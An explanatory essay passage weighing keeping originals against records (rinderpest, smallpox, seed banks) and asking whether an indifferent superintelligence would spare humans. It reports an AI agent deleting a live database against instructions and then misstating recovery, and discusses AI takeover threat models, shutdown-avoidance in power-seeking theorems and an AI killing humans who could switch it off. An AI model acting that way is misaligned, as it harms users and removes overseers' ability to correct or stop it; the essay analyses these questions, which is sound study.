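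Michael Baron, a rinderpest expert at Pirbright, considered an accidental escape from a laboratory the most likely way for the disease to return. FAO estimates that eradication saves Africa alone $920 million a year, so even a small risk of escape can make the original virus expensive to keep. As a made-up example, suppose a freezer of virus had a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing an escape that cost as much as one year of those savings. The expected cost would be $92,000 a year, on top of the cost of running and guarding the freezer. To justify that, the live samples would have to be worth at least $92,000 a year more than their sequences.

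### What a virus sequence can restore

A rinderpest sequence works as a backup because scientists can use it to recreate the live virus. They make a DNA copy of the genome and put it into cells, which produce the virus. King and colleagues note that this method is well established for rinderpest, and that researchers have used it to recover a closely related virus of sheep and goats from DNA built entirely from scratch.

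However, scientists can learn little about how a virus behaves from its sequence alone. They had suspected that one mutation weakened rinderpest, because the vaccine strains carried it, but King and colleagues found the same mutation in dangerous viruses from Russia. To learn how harmful a sequenced virus is, a laboratory may have to rebuild it and infect animals, which would recreate the danger that destroying the virus was meant to remove.

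A sequence also can't show where a sample came from or how sick the animal was. That information comes from labels and notes, which can be wrong. One vaccine that was supposed to come from a Kenyan virus turned out to be closely related to an Indian vaccine. Scientists could check this because they still had several samples, including unopened vials. They have since destroyed those samples, so anyone who doubts a label now has only the sequence and the notes.

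WOAH wants to keep live rinderpest vaccine, which has to be ready when an outbreak starts. Budke and colleagues explain that vaccinating cattle against the related sheep and goat virus doesn't protect them from rinderpest, so there would be no substitute. In 2021, three institutes had vaccine, or the virus needed to make it, for a total of about 2.5 million doses. Under WOAH's 2026 rules, only vaccines, approved vaccine strains and materials for making vaccine count as essential, and holders should destroy virus taken from sick animals. Its genetic sequence is enough for research that can wait.

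*Transboundary Animal Diseases, an Overview of 17 Diseases* points out that the advances that made destroying the samples more acceptable may also have made it easier for the disease to return. Someone with the right skills could rebuild the virus from a published sequence. Sequencing the virus and destroying the samples therefore protects much better against an accident than against a deliberate attack.

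### Why two laboratories still have smallpox

Governments have kept live smallpox virus for more than 40 years after the disease was eradicated. The last natural case was in 1977. Countries then agreed to move the remaining official stocks to two laboratories, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and one at VECTOR in Siberia.

In 1986, a World Health Organization (WHO) committee recommended destroying the smallpox virus. In 1996, the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states make decisions, set a date of 30 June 1999. It has put off the destruction ever since, according to the National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024), a review for the US government. The United States and Russia argued for keeping the stocks in 2011, in what Dawn called a "stormy discussion". Iran led the opposition, and the Assembly postponed the decision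 for another three years, according to MyJoyOnline's *Smallpox decision deferred again*.

The best argument for keeping the smallpox virus is that scientists need it to test drugs. Some strains might be naturally resistant to a drug, so researchers have to test it on a range of them. They may also need live virus to test newer vaccines. Older smallpox vaccines leave a sore that shows they have worked, but some safer ones don't, so researchers need other evidence that people are protected. This research has already helped against another disease, because doctors used a vaccine and a drug developed for smallpox during the 2022 mpox outbreak.

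But researchers can do much of this work with related viruses. The main studies behind American approval of the drug, tecovirimat, used monkeys infected with monkeypox and rabbits infected with rabbitpox. A 2009 review concluded that sequencing requires only the virus's DNA, not live virus.

WHO's advisers have disagreed about which kinds of research need live smallpox virus. According to the People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication*, in 2019 they thought it was still needed to develop drugs, were split over diagnostic tests, and saw no need for it in work on safer vaccines beyond projects already approved. By 2023, after COVID-19 and the mpox outbreak, they considered it essential for all three.

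The People's Health Movement, an international network of health activists, has repeatedly called for the stocks to be destroyed. It argues that the two laboratories still pose some risk because inspectors keep finding things to improve. WHO (2026) inspected the Atlanta laboratory in April and May and found nothing that needed immediate correction, but asked for a plan for further improvements. A good inspection lowers the estimated risk but does not eliminate it. Research on new drugs and vaccines also has no obvious end, so "temporary" storage could continue indefinitely.

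Genetic engineering weakens the arguments both for destroying the two stocks of smallpox virus and for keeping them. The National Academies' *Action Needed to Improve U.S. Smallpox Readiness and Diagnostics, Vaccines, and Therapeutics* (2024) warns that scientists can now engineer the virus, so destroying the stocks would no longer guarantee that smallpox is gone for good. But if scientists could rebuild the virus when they needed it, they would also have less reason to store it.

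The World Health Assembly endorsed keeping the smallpox virus in 2024 and plans to review the decision in 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. Smallpox researchers are using the live virus, whereas most of Pirbright's rinderpest samples had sat in storage without detailed study. Politics may matter too, because both countries that hold smallpox stocks have wanted to keep them.

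### Could DNA sequences replace stored seeds?

Nobody can yet build a crop plant from its DNA sequence, so a sequence can't replace a seed. Bread wheat's genome has about 16 billion letters, roughly a million times as many as the rinderpest virus's. A plant also has to grow from a living cell of its own, whereas a virus needs only a suitable cell to copy it.

DNA sequences can replace seeds for some purposes. If breeders know which gene protects a plant from a disease, they may be able to make that gene from its sequence and insert it into a living crop. But when a new disease appears, they usually don't know which gene to make until they grow the plants and see which survive, because DNA is a poor predictor of rare traits.

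A sequence from one plant would also miss much of the diversity in a packet of seeds. Collectors gather wheat from about 60 plants to catch the less common gene variants, so a record that captured the same diversity would need sequences from about 60 plants. It would still leave out the microbes that live in the seed. A farming community that had lost its traditional potatoes also couldn't regrow them from sequence data alone.

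Destroying the seed would save very little, because storing a wheat sample indefinitely costs only about $10. Seed also can't escape and start an epidemic. Countries that keep seed to control who uses it would lose some of that control if they published sequences instead.

Sequencing makes more sense for seed that a gene bank has already decided to let die, such as the old barley and wheat that CIMMYT is archiving. Breeders might later recover a useful gene from the record, but not the plant itself. The gene bank would have to weigh that chance against the cost of sequencing.

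### Who pays and who loses

Keeping the original makes sense when

value of the original − value of the record > cost of the original − cost of the record

The choice depends on whether the possible future uses of the original, beyond those a record would serve, justify the added expense and danger of keeping it. A better record leaves less reason to keep the original. Keeping wheat seed costs little more than keeping a record, or even less, because seed is cheap to store and a good set of sequences is not. Keeping rinderpest virus carries the risk of an epidemic.

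The value of a record also depends on what people want from the original. A reader looking up an election result loses little when microfilm replaces a newspaper, but a historian of colour printing may lose nearly everything. An agent that valued humans only as a source of information might be satisfied with records of them.

Whoever decides whether to keep an original often doesn't bear the full consequences. A library saves on shelving when it discards newspapers, but future readers bear the loss, so libraries may discard too much. Laboratories may keep too many samples of dangerous viruses, because they benefit from having the research material while farmers elsewhere bear most of the risk of an escape. That helps to explain why WOAH had to press laboratories to destroy their stocks and offer to support the sequencing.

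Some originals survive because nobody has decided what to do with them. When Budke and colleagues contacted institutes that still held rinderpest in 2021, several directors didn't know exactly what was in their stocks and said the material was simply in storage.

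## Would a highly capable agent keep things of low value to it?

An agent with no affection for a thing would still keep it if the chance of needing it later justified the resources needed to keep it. Applied to humans, this reasoning better supports storing a record of them or keeping a small group than leaving eight billion people to live as they choose. An advanced AI that cared about people even slightly might do much more, because keeping them alive would probably take a tiny share of its resources.

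### From seed vaults to people

Humans pay to keep seeds, cells and files that they will probably never need, because these might become useful. The inference is that an advanced AI would plan further ahead and have more resources, so it would also keep things of little present use, including humans.

The argument concerns an AI that is indifferent to humans, neither valuing their lives nor wanting them dead. It would regard people much as a curator regards an untested sample of barley.

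The first two steps are only partly true. People throw away far more than they keep. The US government, for example, permanently keeps only about 3% of its records. The founders of gene banks also wanted national control, prestige and a legacy for their descendants, and an indifferent AI need not care about any of these.

### A letter to a future superintelligence

In 2023 James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller published an open letter to a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They argue that an AI about to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn much more than it knows now, and so should avoid destroying something it may later find a use for. The AI might be able to recreate humans, but they ask whether killing people and then bringing them back would take fewer resources than leaving them alone. If the AI is set on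 killing everyone, they want it to at least make sure first that it could reverse the decision.

Much of this argument comes from Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), which stresses that sparing humans and killing them are not symmetrical choices. An AI that spares humans can still kill them later if it finds a reason, but it cannot undo killing them. Arrow and Fisher described this irreversibility effect for land.

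Turchin also estimates that a space habitat for all of humanity, at ten tonnes of material per person, would weigh around 100 billion tonnes. Earth weighs 60 billion times as much and makes up about half of the solid material within easy reach in the inner Solar System, so the habitat would use less than one part in 100 billion of that material. The International Space Station needs 50 tonnes per person by Turchin's figures, and at that rate the share would still be only about one part in 30 billion.

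The benefit is much harder to estimate. Turchin supposes that humans could be worth 1% of everything the AI has, but does not derive the figure. Humans might have unknown uses, but so might every beetle, mountain and lump of iron ore on Earth. An AI that kept all of them as they are could never build anything, so it would have to rank them, and the mere possibility that humans have a use isn't enough to determine their rank.

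Miller and his co-authors give further reasons why an AI might spare humans. Other powerful agents might trust the AI more if it had treated its creators well, or the AI might be in a simulation that tests how it behaves. These reasons could hold even if the AI had nothing left to learn about humans.

### Humans as a spare for machines

Humans might also be useful as a backup. *Living with AGI* (funnyfranco, 2025) suggests that an AI could keep some people as emergency caretakers. A disaster that disabled machines might leave human brains working, and people are good at improvising repairs.

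The proposal has some support. Ten identical data centres may all fail for the same reason, so a spare that fails for different reasons can be worth more than an eleventh data centre. Humans are also the only spare that has already built an industrial civilisation, and AI itself, from nothing.

But a backup has to be able to restore what was lost, and making advanced computer chips takes a large economy with many specialised trades. A population large enough to rebuild the AI could also build a rival, so keeping it small enough to pose no threat might leave it unable to do the rebuilding. People, unlike seeds, also might not want to restart the AI.

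Funnyfranco expects the AI to deal with this by keeping the population small and making people content and dependent on it. Limits on having children could still provoke resistance, and people conditioned never to want anything different might improvise poorly in an emergency. The AI could also design its own varied backups, including biological ones. Funnyfranco concedes that an AI would not truly need humans for this job and calls the argument weak.

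### Why the option might not last

Option value comes from uncertainty, which a capable agent may be able to remove quickly. One reader answered the letter in the role of an AI that wants only to fill the universe with a pointless shape. Such an AI would probably keep humans at first, because keeping them would take few resources, but it would work hard to find its best strategy. Once it found one, uncertainty would no longer be a reason to keep them.

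Breeders have reason to keep re-examining old barley because new crop diseases keep appearing. Humans would keep their option value to an AI only if new questions kept arising that it could not answer as well without them. Contact with aliens might raise such questions, because human history might help an AI predict how other evolved species behave. A critic of that idea replied that the AI could learn more by creating and studying new forms of life, because it could run experiments on them.

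The same problem of substitutes affects most other jobs that humans might do. AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss it in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that a human working with a chess program now plays worse than the program alone. Even if an AI wanted advice from many points of view, it could design minds that differed more from one another than humans do and used less energy.

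Soares compares humans with cows and horses in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Cows survive in large numbers partly because nobody can yet turn the same feed and land into better meat or milk without them. The number of horses fell sharply once cars could do their work, and the remaining horses survive largely because some people like them.

An AI interested in humans as a source of information might also be satisfied with a record of them. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest it could preserve people's brains or store a description of how their atoms were arranged. Laboratories made a similar choice with rinderpest when they sequenced the virus and destroyed most of the samples.

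Even if an AI needed living humans, it wouldn't need eight billion of them. One published reply to the letter points out that conserving sloths does not require a billion sloths. A few thousand people would preserve most of humanity's genetic diversity, so each additional person would add very little as a sample. The same reply proposes moving them to a space habitat, where the AI could control the air supply.

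### What greater capability changes

The argument so far fits into one rule. An indifferent AI should keep humans if

p × min(V, R) > C

Here p is the chance that the AI later finds a use for humans, V is the value of that use, and C is the cost of keeping them. R is the extra cost of getting the same benefit without having kept them, either by recreating humans or by making a substitute. The smaller of V and R appears because an AI that had killed everyone could choose between spending R on a replacement and going without, which would lose it V.

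Suppose p is 1%, V is a million, R is 10,000 and C is 50. Keeping humans then has an expected benefit of 100, which exceeds C, so it is worthwhile. If the AI becomes more capable and R falls to 1,000, the benefit drops to 10 and keeping them is no longer worthwhile. If C also falls to 5, it is worthwhile again. The decision stays the same when both costs fall by the same proportion.

Raising V from a million to a trillion changes nothing in this example, because the AI never loses more than the cost of a replacement. A huge possible benefit can therefore make the argument work only if nothing else could provide it.

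Greater capability affects each of the six conditions for option value:

| Condition | How capability could favour keeping | How it could favour discarding |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is hard to reverse | Some details of human history would be lost for good | The AI might rebuild humans from cells or records |
| The thing's worth is uncertain | A wider range of plans creates more possible uses | Faster research settles which uses are real |
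| The owner can learn before deciding | A long-lived agent can afford to wait | A race with rivals may punish delay |
| No cheap substitute exists | Humans are the only known minds of their kind that evolved | The AI can design other minds |
| Holding it is cheap | Food and shelter take a smaller share of a larger budget | The same land, energy and time have more valuable uses |
| Someone can find and use it | The AI can keep complete records and check them | It may know enough to see that no use remains |

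Nobody knows which of these effects would be larger, so we can't safely assume that a smarter agent would preserve more. The balance could also change over time. A new AI might have reason to keep humans because it couldn't recreate them, but also reason to remove them because they could still switch it off. Because of that threat, Turchin considers an AI most dangerous when it is young. Once it had spread through the galaxy, it would gain almost nothing from killing people, though it might also have little use for them by then.

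Soares adds that humans could also endanger the AI because, having built one superintelligence, they might build another. Replying to the essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation could guard against this with far less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant calculated that several AI guards per person would use few resources compared with feeding that person.

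### When slight concern would be enough

Christiano's main objection was that Soares had skipped the most important question. If killing humans would raise an AI's resources by only one part in a billion or a trillion, then even a very weak preference for keeping them alive would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on many minor causes, including protecting species that few people will ever see.

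Unlike the argument from option value, this one can hold even if humans aren't useful, but only if the AI cares about them, so it doesn't apply to an AI that is completely indifferent. Soares accepts that slight concern is fairly likely, but thinks it would probably attach to something only roughly like humans. The AI might then replace people with a version it preferred. Soares thinks getting an AI to care about actual people even a little is almost as hard as giving it good values in general.

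Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, estimates what AIs would give up by sparing humans. If AIs had seized power and were expanding industry as fast as possible, they would kill humans as a by-product unless something motivated them not to. Sparing people would mainly delay the expansion, probably by less than a month. The AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Keeping only digital copies of people might take about a trillionth of those resources.

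About 4 billion galaxies are within reach of a civilisation that starts spreading now, according to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, so even a billionth of them would be four galaxies. But one critic compared an AI that slightly liked humans to a shopper who likes peaches a hundred times as much as apples. That shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. The AI could likewise prefer four more galaxies of whatever it liked best.

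Greenblatt replied that there are two kinds of slight concern. The shopper compares totals, whereas many people set aside a small share of what they have for others, however rich they become. Even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Whether an AI's concern would work like this depends on how its training shapes its motives, not on the size of the universe.

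Greenblatt lists three situations in which slight concern would not be enough:

- The AI is impatient. At a discount rate of 4% a year, the figure used for gene bank endowments, a month's delay costs about 0.3% of everything it expects to gain, over three million times as much as a billionth.
- Several AIs are racing for resources, and any that slows down to protect humans loses its share to the others.
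- The AI never gets round to it. People and organisations are bad at carrying out tiny, cheap tasks that have nothing to do with their main work.

Gene banks neglect small tasks too, as the lost key to the maize freezer showed.

These probabilities are personal guesses. Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs would be at least slightly motivated to keep humans alive at 85%, and the chance that they would have this motivation and it would be enough at about 70%. After including deaths during a takeover and from other causes, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over, with a 25% chance of extinction. Christiano also put the chance of billions of deaths at around 50%, mainly because AIs might fight one another or threaten humans while seizing power. A reader of Greenblatt's notes thought the chance that AIs would care even a little was at most 10–15%.

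The way developers build AI gives some reason to expect it to care about people. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models take most of their values from the human writing they learn from, and rejects the idea that an AI would pursue one overriding goal. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing could leave an AI with roughly as much goodwill towards people as humans would have towards a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Few people would let the octopuses die out if saving them were safe and took almost no resources.

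But human writing also describes cruelty and indifference, and humans have driven many species to extinction. A model that can write like a kind person also may not be guided by kindness when it makes decisions. The argument from human values is therefore weaker than the argument about cost, and the conclusion depends on both.

### How an AI would differ from a gene bank's owners

People often neglect stored collections for reasons that might not apply to a single, patient AI. Ministers leave office before anyone discovers that stored seed has died, and countries leave shared backups for others to fund. An AI that controlled everything would get all the benefits of its backups and have nobody else to rely on. It could also live long enough to use what it stored. It should therefore look after valuable collections better than governments do.

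For the same reasons, a highly capable agent might discard worthless things more thoroughly. Some rinderpest samples survived because directors didn't know exactly what was in their freezers. Humans have left many islands, swamps and species alone because using them was too much trouble. An AI that could review everything it owned would keep less by accident, so being less careless than humans wouldn't necessarily make it preserve more.

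Of the five motives that explain why people built gene banks, only expected use and insurance would clearly apply to an indifferent AI with no attachment to its surroundings and nobody to impress.

If several AIs shared power, reputation could matter again, but so could free riding. Each AI might benefit a little from humanity's survival, perhaps as evidence about evolved minds, but prefer that another give up the land and time to ensure it. Human institutions have partly solved such problems with treaties and shared funds, and AIs might do better, but we can't assume that a group of patient agents would cooperate.

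An agent that cares about something may still treat it badly. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* that people campaign for pandas while less appealing species, such as the giant earwig, disappear. Many people would also change what they preserved. If they had the technology, they might alter the screwworm fly so that its larvae no longer ate living animals. An AI with a similar urge to preserve might keep humans but remove loneliness or music from their lives.

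### What the theorems on keeping options show

Some researchers have proved that keeping options open is the best course for most goals. Their results concern what the agent itself can do, not what happens to the things around it, so they don't show that a highly capable agent would keep things of low value to it.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one final outcome, and the right door lets the agent choose any of three others. If every ranking of the four outcomes is equally likely, the agent's favourite is behind the right door in three cases out of four. An observer who knew nothing about the agent's goal should therefore expect it to choose the right door.

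Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They model the world as a set of states, with a reward for each state and actions that move the agent between them. They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If one action's long-term outcomes include a copy of all of another's, plus more, a patient agent does best by taking the first action under most reward functions. "Most" means that, for any assignment of rewards, swapping them between states favours the larger set of outcomes at least as often as the smaller one. Shutting an agent down usually leaves it with very few outcomes, so most goals give it a reason to avoid being switched off.

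A gene bank curator keeps barley because the curator doesn't know what it is worth, whereas Turner's agent already knows its goal and how its world works. In these theorems, only the observer is uncertain. The agent goes through the right-hand door because its favourite outcome happens to be there, not because it wants time to learn.

The same counting can favour destruction. Suppose that leaving a planet alone leads to one final outcome, while using its material allows any of nine others. If every ranking of the ten outcomes is equally likely, using the material is best for nine goals in ten. The people on the planet would lose all their options, but the theorem covers only the agent's. If those people could switch the agent off, removing them would also protect the agent's options.

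The theorems are also limited as forecasts, because they describe agents that choose perfectly and because developers do not pick goals for AI at random. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the reasoning to many agents that choose imperfectly, as long as changing their goals can readily redirect their behaviour. But no one can use the results to predict which goals training will produce.

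### Training agents to avoid irreversible damage

An agent rewarded only for its task may break whatever is in its way. For example, a robot that earns points for crossing a room quickly has no reason to walk around a vase. Researchers have therefore tried to make agents preserve things by penalizing irreversible changes.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). The agent's reward becomes

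task reward − λ × average of max(B(x) − A(x), 0)

The average covers every possible state x of the world. A(x) measures how easily the agent can reach x after acting, from 0 for impossible to 1 for immediate, and B(x) measures how easily it could have reached x if it had done nothing. The designer chooses λ, the weight given to lost possibilities. If breaking the vase saves a step worth 1 but puts a fifth of all states permanently out of reach, a λ of 10 makes the penalty 2, so the robot walks around the vase because the penalty exceeds the gain.

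Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli developed a related method in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), which penalises an agent for becoming either more or less able to pursue a set of other goals. The penalty therefore discourages it from gaining power as well as from breaking things. In later work, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the idea in a game with living patterns that an agent could easily wreck. Agents trained with the penalty did less damage while still completing much of their task.

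These results come from small simulated worlds, but they count against the idea that any competent agent preserves things by default. The ordinary agents in the experiments broke things because their reward didn't penalize it. But these agents were far too simple to think about future uses, so their behavior can't show what a superintelligence would work out for itself.

The reachability penalty also weakens as an agent becomes more capable. A robot that can make a perfect new vase incurs little penalty for breaking the old one. An AI that could recreate humanity from a record might keep "a world with humans in it" within reach even after killing everyone alive. To prevent that, designers would have to count the loss of particular people, not just the loss of humans as a type.

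Today's AI agents sometimes destroy things even when keeping them would take no effort. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, despite instructions to make no changes. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. The accident shows that an agent can cause a loss by mistake, without weighing what the thing was worth, though one case doesn't show how often this happens.

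### Four ways that humans could survive

"Keeping humans" could mean four quite different things, which would appeal to an AI for different reasons:

| Outcome | What would survive | Rough cost to the AI | Why it might choose this |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record | Genomes, writings and perhaps brain scans | Milligrams of storage | It might have questions about humans later |
| Frozen material | Cells, embryos or brains | Storage and cooling | A record might leave out something important |
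| A small living population | A few thousand people and some of their skills | A base of several thousand tonnes or less | It needs living people, as a sample or a backup |
| People living well | Today's people, with their freedom and communities | Perhaps a billionth of its long-term resources | It cares about them |

The first and third figures are Turchin's estimates, and the last is Greenblatt's for leaving Earth habitable. An AI interested only in option value would choose the outcome that kept the option open with the fewest resources. If it could answer nearly all of its later questions from a record, the added benefit of keeping people alive would have to justify all the extra resources required.

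A record could be enough to bring back the species without saving anyone alive today. A discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes how an AI might restart humanity from genetic data after everyone now living had died. AIs would play the part of the first human society, and Internet archives would supply the culture. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it possible that an AI would sell such records to aliens, who might run digital copies of people for their own purposes.

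Frozen material has similar limits. If an AI must kill people, Turchin asks it to freeze or scan their brains so that it could revive them later. Cells and embryos would preserve genes but no memories, and frozen zoos have found that turning cells into healthy animals also takes eggs, surrogate mothers and keepers. Digital copies are harder to classify because a running copy might think and feel. If an AI copies a person and destroys the original, Greenblatt counts that person as dead unless they would have agreed to it on reflection.

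A small living population would preserve the species, but its members might have little control over their lives. One reader worried that the letter to a superintelligence could reduce the risk of extinction while increasing the risk of great suffering, because its arguments give an AI a reason to keep humans but not to treat them well. Funnyfranco's caretakers would be comfortable, but only because the AI had shaped what they could want.

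Being useful to an AI could even make people's lives worse. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that farmed animals suffer as a side effect of being valuable, because farmers arrange the animals' lives around producing meat, milk and eggs. An AI that kept humans as a backup or a research sample would have a similar reason to arrange human lives around that purpose. An AI that had no use for people but wished them well would lack that reason and could let them live much as they pleased.
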